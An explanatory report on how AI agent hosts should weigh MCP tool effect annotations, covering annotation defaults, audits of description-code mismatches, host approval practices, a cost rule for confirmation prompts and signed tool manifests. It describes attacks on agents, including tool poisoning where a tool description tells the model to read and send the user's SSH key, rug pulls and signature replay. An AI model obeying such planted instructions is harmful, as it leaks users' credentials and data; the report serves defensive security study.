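# Provenance and trust models for AI agent tool metadata

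## Tool effect declarations and who makes them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can search a mailbox, query a database or delete a file by having the surrounding application run the right tool. Each tool's supplier writes metadata that describes what the tool is for and how to call it. The metadata also includes effect declarations, which state what calling the tool does to the world, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Applications use these declarations to decide whether to run a tool immediately or ask the user first. A declaration's provenance is where it came from and whether anyone has altered it since. A trust model is a rule for deciding whose declarations to accept. An application needs one because it usually cannot determine what a tool will do before running it, and the person who wrote the declaration may have been careless, mistaken or dishonest.

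### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic popularised in November 2024. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) recount in *Systematization of Knowledge* that before MCP, every model provider needed a custom connector for every data source, or M × N connectors for M providers and N sources. With a common protocol, each provider and each source does the work once. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), described MCP as the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services. When MCP's maintainers announced its newest revision on 28 July, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month across the main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

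The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the application a person works in, for example a chat program or a code editor; it runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls. The server supplies the tools, either as a process on the user's own machine or as a remote service. Between them sits the client, a connecting component inside the host, and the host creates a separate client for each server. The full conversation stays with the host, which also enforces consent and security policy, so the decision to believe or disbelieve a server's declarations falls to the host. (MCP's documents often assign this duty to "the client", which comes to the same thing, since the client is part of the host.)

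To discover tools, the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a list of tool definitions. In the example on the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page, the list holds one tool, `get_weather`, which requires a location as text. The reply includes a freshness hint of 300,000 milliseconds, so the client can reuse the list for five minutes. The host then gives the definitions to the model. If the user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks `get_weather`, and the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the argument "New York". The server runs its code and returns the temperature as text. The model can call the tool without a separate instruction from the user, although the specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

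A tool definition has a short list of fields:

- `name`, the identifier that the client uses in a call
- `title` and `icons`, both optional, for display to people
- `description`, an account in ordinary language of what the tool does
- `inputSchema`, the parameters the tool accepts, and optionally `outputSchema`, the structure of what it returns
- `annotations`, optional structured statements about how the tool behaves

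Effect declarations appear in a tool's description as prose and in its annotations as true-or-false values that a program can act on. The party that wrote or chose the tool's code also writes both declarations, and no step in the exchange compares them with that code. If the server is remote, the host never receives the code.

### The four annotations and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has four annotations that describe a tool's effects. Its schema, the formal listing of the protocol's data types, defines each one and sets the default a host should assume when the server sends no value.

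| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | Value that lowers caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds | true | false |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open range of outside entities, as a web search does | true | false |

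Under these defaults, a host that receives a tool with no annotations should assume that the tool changes things, perhaps destructively, has a further effect each time it runs, and reaches the outside world. A publisher, the person or organisation that releases a server and writes its definitions, therefore gains nothing by declaring `destructiveHint` true to a host that applies the defaults strictly, because the host already assumes this. Any declaration that changes such a host's behaviour makes it less cautious. Declarations of this sort, such as `readOnlyHint` true or `destructiveHint` false, are called safe-side declarations. They are useful when accurate but dangerous otherwise.

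In practice the asymmetry is slightly weaker. The Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote in a March 2026 post that many servers ship without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they honour the defaults. A client that doesn't strictly honour them can show a warning when `destructiveHint` is explicitly set to true but not when it is omitted, so an honest publisher of a dangerous tool still has some reason to set it.

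`readOnlyHint` has the most influence on how a client treats a tool. The maintainers give skipping the confirmation dialog as an example of what a client might do when the value is true, and they describe this kind of automatic approval as reasonable when the server is trusted. (The general principles in the Model Context Protocol overview are stricter on paper, requiring hosts to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool.) The schema also gives `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` a meaning only when `readOnlyHint` is false, so wrongly setting it to true makes a host that follows the schema disregard both. This happens even when a definition contradicts itself by declaring a tool both read-only and destructive.

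Unlike the other hints, `openWorldHint` helps a host decide how to handle a call's result as well as whether to make the call. A tool that reads web pages can return text that an attacker wrote, and a host may want to examine that text before the model acts on it. The right value also depends on where the server runs. The maintainers point out that "external" might mean outside a company's network or only outside the user's machine, so an honest publisher could declare a value that a particular host would consider wrong.

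### The dispute over hints that cannot be trusted

The maintainers added tool annotations to MCP in the revision of 26 March 2025, through pull request 185 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, agreed that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another reviewer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even `title`, which was then an annotation, and especially those that describe what a tool does.

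According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers' later account, the specification ended in a compromise. It labels every annotation a hint, requires clients to treat hints as untrusted by default, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server. Hosmer's position, that annotations should have no effect without trust, is easy to follow. But a host that cannot tell servers apart would have to discard every annotation, including the accurate ones, and ask the user about everything.

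By March 2026 the maintainers had distinguished display titles from effect declarations. They wrote that a title is useful even from an untrusted server, since the worst outcome is a bad label, but that a `readOnlyHint` from such a server has no practical use, because the decision it informs makes sense only if the host believes the hint. This position differs from Hosmer's on titles but comes very close to his on effect declarations. Spahr-Summers's question remains open for any host that has not yet worked out which servers it trusts.

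The Model Context Protocol revisions of November 2025 and 28 July 2026 contain the same rule, that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers", where the capitals mark a binding requirement. The change list for the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) has nine major and twelve minor changes. They remove the opening handshake, make tool lists cacheable and tighten the handling of login credentials, but none of them changes the four annotations or specifies how a server comes to be trusted.

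Other parts of MCP's documentation word the rule differently. A note in the Model Context Protocol schema advises that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers, which is closer to what Hosmer wanted. The Model Context Protocol overview applies the same caution to descriptions of tool behaviour in general, and acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. None of these passages provides a test for whether a server is trusted, so the rule, read literally, allows a host to trust every server or none.

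The Model Context Protocol maintainers reported that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. A user who adds a server because it looks useful therefore vouches for all its annotations, usually without knowing it. In 2026, an interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare, Anthropic and other organizations began forming to work through proposals for new annotations. There were six such proposals, according to the Model Context Protocol page on the group.

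### A contacts server with a false declaration

An invented case makes the problem easier to follow. Suppose that an independent developer publishes a server for an address-book service that another company runs. This is a third-party server, since its publisher and the company whose service it acts on are different parties. One of its tools has this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "sync_contacts",
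  "description": "Brings the user's contacts up to date.",
  "inputSchema": { "type": "object", "additionalProperties": false },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

`sync_contacts` updates a user's contacts, but it also deletes any entry it treats as a duplicate. A user installs the server and later asks the agent whether the address book is current. The model picks `sync_contacts` from the list, and the host skips the confirmation because `readOnlyHint` is true. The server then merges the entries for a father and son who are both named John Murphy, and the father's telephone number is lost. If the developer had left the annotations out, the host would have correctly assumed that the tool modifies data and may destroy it.

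The definition does not show why the read-only annotation is false, because the host receives the same text whatever the reason. The developer may have copied the annotation from a template, or not thought of cleaning up duplicates as modification. The tool may have been read-only until a later version added the clean-up. Or the developer may have lied, knowing that users abandon tools that keep asking for permission.

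Tool metadata can also do harm through tool poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in a tool's description, where the model reads them but the user usually does not. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which introduced the term, demonstrated the attack with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description included instructions to read the user's private SSH key, a login credential, and pass it to the tool as an extra argument.

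A rug pull is a change to a tool's definition or behaviour after a user or host has approved it. For example, if `sync_contacts` had been correctly declared read-only when it was approved and had begun deleting entries a month later, that would be a rug pull, whether or not its description changed.

### Four questions about a declaration

Whether a host should act on the `readOnlyHint` of `sync_contacts` depends on who declared it, whether it has changed, whether it is true, and who is accountable if it is false.

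Because each client talks to exactly one server, the host knows which connection delivered a tool's definition, but the connection doesn't identify the person or company behind the server. Servers can state their own names, but any developer, including an impostor, can call a server "Contacts". The Model Context Protocol specification warns that these names may not be unique and advises against relying on them even to tell two servers apart.

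MCP allows a server's tool list to change over time, and a server that supports change notifications should send one to clients that have subscribed to them. Because the notice comes from the server that made the change, a malicious server can simply not send it. The NSA warned that an already approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without fresh approval, and that users often do not learn of it. Its examples include a demonstration in which researchers used a malicious server to expose a user's WhatsApp messages. The server showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. Gaire and colleagues also list altering tool definitions after installation among the methods of malicious developers.

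Even if a host knew who developed `sync_contacts` and knew that the definition had not changed since release, the declaration could still be false and the father's number would still be gone. A declaration is true if it matches what the code does, and the code may do different things on different days. `sync_contacts` deletes nothing from an address book without duplicates, so a tester who tried it on one would find the declaration accurate.

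Someone is accountable for a declaration only if others can identify them, prove they made it, and impose consequences if it is false. The user who lost a contact may have only an account name on a code-sharing site, which may not identify anyone. Even with a real name, the user would need a record of what the server declared on the day of the call, because the server can send a corrected definition the next morning. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or only minimal operational data, which makes accountability significantly harder to establish after an incident. If the user can name the developer and prove that they made a false declaration, the developer may still have promised nothing and have nothing to lose.

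## How often declarations are wrong and when one is worth acting on

A host could reasonably act on the read-only annotation of `sync_contacts`, even if nobody can hold the tool's developer to account, if false declarations are rare enough and the losses from them are small enough. Researchers have measured errors in tool descriptions more thoroughly than errors in annotations. They have mostly counted how many tools carry annotations and traced how hosts respond to them.

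### Descriptions that do not match the code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, checked whether tool descriptions match the code that runs. By "description" they mean a tool's name, input schema and prose description together. They call a tool inconsistent if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The function that the description claims differs from the function that the code performs.
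- The code has an effect on its environment that the description does not disclose. (In set terms, the actual effects are not a subset of the claimed effects.)

A tool fails the condition on effects only if it understates them, for example by performing a deletion it didn't disclose. A tool that discloses a deletion it never performs still meets the standard. This suits a host, since only an understatement makes the host less careful than it should be.

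Mismatched functions include cases where a tool does less than described, more than described or something else entirely, and cases where the description is too vague to show what the tool does. Undisclosed effects include changes to stored data or settings, leaks of data to outsiders and heavy use of computing resources. One real tool was described as converting a "local" PDF file to text, but it uploaded the file to an external service. Another was described as saving generated code to a file, but it also changed the file's permissions.

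To find such cases at scale, Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker, which analyses source code without running it. For each tool it collects the description, the function that implements the tool, the helper functions up to three levels down, and any sensitive operations such as network requests. It then puts up to three questions to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. Direct prompt: is the description consistent with the code?
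2. Reverse prompt: is the description inconsistent with the code?
3. Arbitration, only if the first two answers differ: given both sets of reasons, which label is right?

The program needs both prompts because the model tends to go along with a question's framing. Shi and colleagues tested this on 400 real tools they labelled by hand. The direct prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistent tools. The reverse prompt alone found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. With arbitration, the program found 97.46% of the inconsistent tools, and 96.00% of its alarms were correct.

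The recall figure is probably too high. Half of the 400 tools came from those that DCIChecker had labelled inconsistent, although such tools make up only about a ninth of the full set. Among the 200 tools with a clean label, the researchers found 5 that were inconsistent. If the same 2.5% held for every tool with a clean label, the program would have missed about 380 inconsistent tools and correctly found about 1,830, a recall of roughly 83%. An estimate based on five misses is uncertain, but the published error rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

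The full set contained 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of these tools, 17,030 had a description to audit, and DCIChecker labelled 1,907 of them (11.2%) inconsistent. Mismatched functionality was the main problem in 75.2% of cases. The most common kind, at 35.4% of all cases, was overclaiming, where a tool does less than described. An agent that picks such a tool may fail at its task without damaging anything. In a worse example, a trading tool was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders without asking.

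Undeclared side effects were the main problem in the other 24.8% of cases, or about 2.8% of the audited tools. This is not the share of safe-side annotations that are false. DCIChecker does not examine annotations, so it would not flag a tool with an accurate description and a false `readOnlyHint`. The 2.8% also includes data leaks, which a tool can cause without modifying anything. But Shi and colleagues counted each case only under its main type, so a tool that is described as searching files but deletes them would count as mismatched functionality and fall outside the 2.8%.

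The errors were concentrated on a small share of servers. At least one inconsistent tool appeared on 775 servers (35%), but 183 servers (8.27%) accounted for 60.3% of all cases. Shi and colleagues suggest that tools on the same server often share templates and writing habits, so the same mistake recurs. An average error rate therefore describes few servers well, since most have no detected errors and a small group has many.

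Directory operators who review servers with general security scanners would miss most of these errors. Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, is meant to find other kinds of risk. It raised an alert of at least medium severity for 50 of the 197 inconsistent tools that the researchers had confirmed by hand.

### How many tools carry annotations

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) requested a tool list from each of the 9,234 remote servers listed on 27 July 2026 in the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers. More than half of the servers answered, listing 98,291 tools in total. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one annotation, but that share falls to 52.8% without one publisher, which supplied 45.0% of all the tools and set all four annotations on every one of them.

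Only 3.1% of the tools declared a destructive operation (3.2% without the dominant publisher). About 63% were declared either read-only or limited to non-destructive changes, but that share falls to roughly a third without the dominant publisher. Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools, so their census cannot show how many of these declarations are true. Many probably are, since plenty of tools only look things up.

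In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers that run on the user's own machine and are distributed through npm, the main channel for JavaScript software. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairing anything, and 195 started. Those servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations, compared with 41.5% of tools on a hand-picked set of reference servers and popular community servers.

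Popularity alone does not explain the difference. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers on GitHub, and only 325 of the tools had annotations.

In Afsar's sample, every server that offered tools had annotations on either all of them (72 servers) or none (122). This suggests that publishers annotate by habit, often without judging each tool separately. Trofimov and Novikov similarly warn that an annotation's presence is weak evidence that anybody chose its value. In their census, 39.9% of the tools had the same combination of values (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world), but only 7.3% did when the dominant publisher was excluded.

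### What hosts do with annotations

Most hosts ignore annotations. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 developer kits for building agents) to find what each does by default when the model calls an ordinary MCP tool.

| Default behaviour | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Asks the user before ordinary calls | 7 |
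| Decides from the tool's annotations | 1 |
| Lets a language model decide | 1 |
| Has no approval step | 32 |

Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, is the host that uses annotations to decide whether to ask the user for approval. It asks unless the annotations describe a tool as non-destructive and either read-only or confined to a closed domain. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, is among the seven hosts that ask, but it skips the question for tools marked read-only. Setting `destructiveHint` to true made no difference in 39 of the 41 hosts, which either would have asked anyway or still didn't ask.

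Yao and colleagues sampled 269 destructive tools from servers in the registry and paired each one with each host. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Nothing in the default setup required a person to approve the call in 60.7% of the pairs with applications, or in 74.9% of the pairs across all 41 hosts. An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own.

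These are shares of possible combinations, not of actual calls, and they depend on which hosts are in the sample. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, based on their documentation, the 60.7% fell to 47.5%.

Yao and colleagues then calculated that the share of pairs with no approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4% if every host asked for approval before using any tool not annotated read-only or non-destructive. This policy is close to what the protocol's cautious defaults imply. If every host only passed on the confirmation questions that servers ask, the share would be 56.7%. Hosts could get most of the drop to 5.4% without trusting any publisher, because tools with no annotations would trigger a prompt.

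The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose servers declare them safe. The user's protection from these tools depends on whether the host relies on the declaration, so this is where trust in the publisher matters.

The true remainder is probably larger. Yao and colleagues identified destructive tools with a program that looks for signs such as "delete" in a tool's name or `destructiveHint` set to true, so it could easily miss one with an innocuous name, such as `sync_contacts`. In 40 repositories whose tools the researchers listed in full, the program failed to flag 83% of the destructive ones. Adding these unflagged tools raises the remainder to at least 10.6% across all hosts. It could be higher still because the researchers assumed that any tool the program didn't find at all had no annotations and would therefore trigger a prompt.

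However, not every tool in the remainder has a false declaration. An email tool that sets `destructiveHint` to false arguably follows MCP's schema, since sending a message only adds something, but Yao and colleagues count the tool as destructive. The language models that labelled the tools were also somewhat strict. Two human annotators disagreed with the label on 5 of the 56 tools they were sure about, judging the action reversible or harmless each time.

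Stricter defaults would also mean many more prompts. Among tools that the program had flagged but that were not destructive, the share of pairs in which an application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Across all hosts, it would rise from 19.9% to 82.4%. The comparison excludes tools that never looked destructive, so these figures do not show the increase for harmless tools in general.

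The 5.4% and 10.6% figures are shares of destructive tools, so they don't give the chance that a given safe-side declaration is wrong. For that, a host needs the share of tools with safe-side declarations that are destructive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 tools are destructive and 20 of those declare themselves safe. If 400 of the 800 harmless tools also declare themselves safe, then 20 of 420 safe-side declarations are wrong, or about 5%. If only 100 of the harmless tools do so, the share is 20 of 120, or about 17%. Accurate annotation by honest publishers therefore makes all safe-side declarations, including false ones, more believable.

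### When to skip the prompt

A host can compare the cost of asking with the harm that asking is likely to prevent. The comparison needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that this call does harm that the tool's declaration does not disclose
- *d*, the chance that a person who is asked would catch the harm and refuse the call
- *L*, the loss if the harm happens
- *c*, the cost of asking, which is mainly the person's time

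If the host skips the prompt, its expected loss is p × L. If it asks, it incurs c for certain, and the harm still gets through whenever the person misses it, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Skipping is cheaper when

p × L < c + p × (1 − d) × L,

which simplifies to

**p × d × L < c.**

Similar rules exist for other decisions about when a machine should ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, consider an agent that can act on its own prediction or hand the decision to a person. They prove that an agent with a correct estimate of its own accuracy minimises expected cost by handing over whenever the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of the person's labour. Their model leaves out *d* because it assumes the person always gets the decision right. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) allows for human answers that are wrong or uninformative,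 and traces the approach to the classical theory of the value of information.

Suppose, for illustration, that asking costs $0.10, that the undisclosed harm would cost $500, and that a person would catch it half the time. The break-even value of *p* is then 0.10 / (0.5 × 500) = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. At that rate, 2,500 prompts would cost $250 and prevent, on average, $250 in losses. If the host estimates the chance of undisclosed harm at less than 1 in 2,500, it should skip the prompt.

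A declaration that a tool is safe is therefore worth acting on if it lowers *p* from above the break-even value to below it. A declaration from an unknown publisher may barely change *p*, because a dishonest publisher would send the same `readOnlyHint` as an honest one.

The $0.10 is a plausible cost for a quick decision. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds per prompt, which is worth $0.10 at $45 an hour.

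Prompts can also lead users to refuse useful calls. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), reviewers who saw a conventional approval prompt refused 8.3% of harmless requests. If each mistaken refusal costs a dollar, that adds about $0.08 to *c*.

### How often people catch the harm

The assumption that people catch half of all harmful calls fits these two experiments. When Yan's participants had to approve each action, they blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond their instructions. When Hossain and colleagues' reviewers saw a conventional prompt, they refused 45% of unsafe requests. But half of the requests in Hossain's experiment were unsafe, as were 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's. People who meet a harmful call once in thousands of prompts are unlikely to stay as alert.

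Evidence from programmers points to much lower values. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent. That figure does not reveal how many dangerous calls they miss, since most prompts are probably for safe commands. According to an account by Hyrax of a test with deliberately dangerous commands, people caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With *c* and *L* as before, the break-even value changes considerably:

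| Chance that a person catches the harm (*d*) | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0004 (1 in 2,500) |
| 0.17 | 0.0012 (about 1 in 850) |
| 0.05 | 0.004 (1 in 250) |

*d* may be even lower for harm that a tool does not disclose. A prompt for `sync_contacts` would show a reassuring name, no arguments and nothing to suggest a deletion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a similar problem with file operations. Of the 290 reports it covers, 31 involved approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

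Better prompts can help when the host has relevant facts to show. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers caught 67.5% of unsafe requests when they saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, and 75.8% when a display combined the same facts into one statement of the consequence. The difference between these two designs could be due to chance. Reviewers took more than 30 seconds per decision with either design, compared with 16 with the conventional prompt. For `sync_contacts`, even a complete log would not help before the first harmful call, because the relevant fact is in the server's code.

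As *d* falls, the rule favours skipping more prompts, but the calls are no safer. If people would almost never catch the harm, asking them is a waste of time even when the harm is likely. The host then has to compare the expected loss, p × L, with the benefit of making the call. If the loss is too large, the host should refuse the call or run the tool under restrictions that prevent the harm.

Frequent prompts may also make people less attentive to later ones. If so, a host that asks about 82.6% of harmless but suspicious-looking tools leaves people less attentive when it asks about dangerous ones. But fewer prompts do not guarantee more careful answers. Yan's participants who set their own rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among those who were asked about everything.

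### Why a tool's error rate is not a call's risk

The hardest quantity to estimate is *p*, the chance that a particular call does harm. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 2.8% of audited tools, but this published rate can't be used as *p* because it measures a share of tools, not how often calls do harm. Using it would set *p* at 70 times the break-even value of 0.0004, and the host would have to ask about everything.

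Suppose, for illustration, that a tool's read-only declaration has a 2.8% chance of being false. If a falsely declared tool did harm on every call, *p* would be 0.028. If it did harm on one call in a thousand, *p* would be 0.000028, well below the break-even value, and the host should skip the prompt. The break-even point is about one harmful call in 70.

`sync_contacts` falls between these extremes, depending on the address book. The next call has no chance of losing a contact if the user has no apparent duplicates, but may be almost certain to lose one if the user has two John Murphys. *CASEL* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding when an agent should check with a person, accounts for this variation by defining the chance of failure separately for each call, given its arguments, the history so far and the current state of the environment.

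Users also call some tools more often than others. A person might call a well-maintained calendar tool hundreds of times and an obscure converter once, yet a survey of tools counts both equally. A small share of servers supplied most of the inconsistencies that Shi, Zhang and colleagues found, so a user's exposure depends heavily on whether they have installed any of those servers.

If the publisher is malicious, *p* is not a stable frequency. The publisher can make the tool behave well until it handles something valuable, so a low rate of past harm is weak evidence about the next call, and any loss is likely to be larger than average.

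A host also can't safely leave the estimate to its language model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and found that most estimated their own accuracy poorly. How readily the models acted without asking also varied widely, even between models from the same developer. One tended to act when it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, while others tended to ask even when they were very likely to be right.

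Testing a tool directly is possible but slow. To be 95% confident that the chance of harm is below 0.0004, a tester would need about 7,500 calls with no harmful results. The calls would have to resemble the user's own, and the tool would have to stay the same afterwards. A host will seldom have such a record for one version of one tool, so it has to estimate *p* largely from what it knows about the publisher, starting with the publisher's identity.

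## Signed tool manifests and the identity behind the key

A host that bases its trust in a declaration on who published it must first know that the publisher wrote it. A digital signature can establish part of this. The publisher uses a secret private key to compute a signature over a document. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only a holder of the private key can make one. The document can be a single tool definition or a manifest, which lists all of a server's tools with their declared effects. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text, but it doesn't identify that person or show that the text is true.

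Gaire and colleagues recount that package registries and browser-extension stores started out open, and that malicious uploads later forced their operators to adopt stronger signing and publisher checks. MCP is at an earlier stage. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists as weaknesses unsigned tool definitions and the lack of a permanent record of how definitions change.

### Signing the definition of `sync_contacts`

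Suppose the developer of `sync_contacts` hears about the lost phone number, corrects `readOnlyHint` to false and decides to sign the new definition. The *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026), a draft for the command-line program Assay, gives a full procedure for signing it.

The developer's program first has to settle on one way of writing the definition. JSON, the text format of tool definitions, allows the same content to appear in many forms. Programs can order the fields differently or add spaces, and they disagree about numbers: Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, gives the example of 1.0, which JavaScript writes as 1 and Python as 1.0. A signature applies to exact bytes, so one extra space would make a genuine signature fail. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published as RFC 8785, removes this freedom by sorting the field names, deleting the spaces between elements and fixing the format of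 numbers. The corrected definition becomes a single line of 177 bytes:

```
{"annotations":{"readOnlyHint":false},"description":"Brings the user's contacts up to date.","inputSchema":{"additionalProperties":false,"type":"object"},"name":"sync_contacts"}
```

The program then takes four steps:

1. It puts a label in front of the line, stating the type of document and the length. This prevents anyone from passing off a signature on another type of document as a signature on a tool.
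2. It signs the labelled text with the developer's private key, using an algorithm called Ed25519.
3. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the line, a 256-bit fingerprint that changes unpredictably if any byte changes.
4. It attaches the signature, the hash and a key ID (a hash of the public key) to the definition in an extra field.

To check a signed tool manifest, a host removes the signature field, canonicalises the rest and compares the hashes. It uses the key ID to find the public key, verifies the signature, and accepts the tool only if the key is on the host's own list of trusted keys. The procedure covers every field except the signature field, including the annotations.

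Suppose the user's company routes MCP traffic through a gateway, and an intruder there changes `readOnlyHint` back to true. The line shrinks to 176 bytes and its hash no longer matches. The intruder can substitute the new hash, since computing one requires no secret, but then the signature fails. If the intruder signs the altered definition with a new key, the signature is valid, but the host rejects it because the key is not on its list. Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan*, the documentation of another signing program, also distinguishes an invalid signature from a valid one by an untrusted publisher.

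The intruder's best option is to delete the signature. Under the Assay draft, a host accepts unsigned tools unless its policy requires signatures, so a host without that policy would accept the altered definition and skip the confirmation. A host that requires signatures would reject the altered definition, but it would also have to reject every tool whose publisher doesn't sign.

The draft also doesn't protect against replay, the reuse of an old but genuine signature. If the developer had also signed the earlier definition, with `readOnlyHint` set to true, the intruder could send that one and it would verify. The date in the signature field doesn't help, because the signature doesn't cover it. Signing tools one at a time also lets an intermediary drop a tool from the list or mix definitions from different releases. A signature over a whole manifest, with a version number and an expiry date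 inside it, would let a host detect most such changes.

The signer and verifier must also agree on every signed byte, which is easy to get wrong. The Assay draft correctly gives the length of the document label as 35 bytes in one example but gives it as 38 in another. A program that used the wrong length would reject genuine signatures.

### What a signature adds to an encrypted connection

An intruder usually can't change an annotation on a direct connection to a remote server, because TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, detects changes in transit. TLS also confirms that the host reached the domain it asked for, but not that the domain is trustworthy. As Metere (2026) writes in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, "A valid certificate for evil.example is still a valid certificate." OAuth, the authorisation standard that MCP uses, checks only whether the user may use the server.

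A signature on a tool definition becomes useful when someone other than the publisher stores or forwards the definition. This may become more common, since the July revision of MCP lets a server mark its tool list as cacheable by shared intermediaries (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A signature also helps if an intruder takes over the server, provided the publisher keeps the private key on another machine. But if the server signs its definitions automatically, the intruder can sign false ones the same way.

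With a local server, the tool definition comes from a program already on the user's computer. The vulnerable stage is the delivery of that program, so the publisher needs to sign the whole package, code and definitions together.

### Three designs and the fields they sign

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface that adds signatures, version numbers and permissions to MCP. The provider signs a definition made up of the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version and required permissions. This list doesn't include annotations, but Bhatt and colleagues want the signature to cover the entire definition. A developer implementing ETDI could therefore either include annotations or leave them out and still follow the published description.

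An ETDI client checks a definition as follows:

1. It verifies the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if this fails.
2. It looks for a version of the tool that the user has already approved. If the tool is new, or its version number is higher than the approved one, the client asks the user to approve it.
3. If the version number is unchanged, the client compares the hash of the definition with the stored hash and asks again if they differ.
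4. It stores the version, the hash and the permissions for next time.

When the client in the pseudocode receives an older version, it logs a warning, and a comment leaves the choice between allowing, warning and blocking to local policy. Unless the policy blocks the older version, the client then saves it as the approved one without asking the user. Someone could therefore replay the old definition of `sync_contacts` against a client that doesn't block older versions.

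The permissions are a useful second declaration of a tool's effects. If `sync_contacts` requested permission to modify contacts in its signed definition but was annotated as read-only, a host could notice the contradiction before the first call.

In ETDI's OAuth-based variant, an identity provider, such as a company's login service, issues a signed token that names the tool, its version and its permissions. The client then needs to trust a few identity providers instead of keeping a key for every publisher, and a provider can revoke a token after a compromise. The token's accuracy still depends on what the publisher told the identity provider about the tool.

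*MCPS* is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Sharif submitted the first version in March 2026 as an individual, without the backing of an IETF working group, and revised it in August. A tool's author signs four fields: the name, the description, the input schema and the author's origin, which is a web address. The signature does not cover the tool's annotations, although Sharif describes it in the summary as covering the full tool object. An intermediary could therefore change `readOnlyHint` from false to true without invalidating the signature.

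MCPS has a separate signature for each message, which would cover the annotations in a tool list. But the server signs each message it sends, and that server may not belong to the tool's author. The author's origin field is meant to catch unauthorised hosting. A client compares it with the server's address and warns the user or rejects the tool if they differ. An author who wants other companies to host the tool leaves the field empty. One of those companies could then change the annotations, sign the message with its own key, and pass both checks.

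The August draft also relies on MCP's opening handshake to agree on security features, but the July revision of MCP had already removed that handshake. Sharif would have to redesign this part for the current protocol.

A third design has a similar name but a different purpose. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, first released in January under another title, use "manifest" to mean a record of one tool call. The record has the form

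M = (M_u, M_m, τ),

where M_u holds the user's visible request, M_m holds details such as the chosen model, the tool and the permitted scope, and τ is a timestamp. The system checks this record against the operator's policy, signs it, verifies the signature before running the tool, and adds the record to a log. The publisher of the tool signs nothing, and the annotations play no part.

Jamshidi and colleagues tested the system with up to 50,000 records and three language models. Running time grew almost in proportion to the number of records (R² = 0.998), and verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices, so the time signatures take is no obstacle. The system rejected more than 98.7% of expired, malformed, replayed and forbidden requests, but up to 13 in every thousand could still get through.

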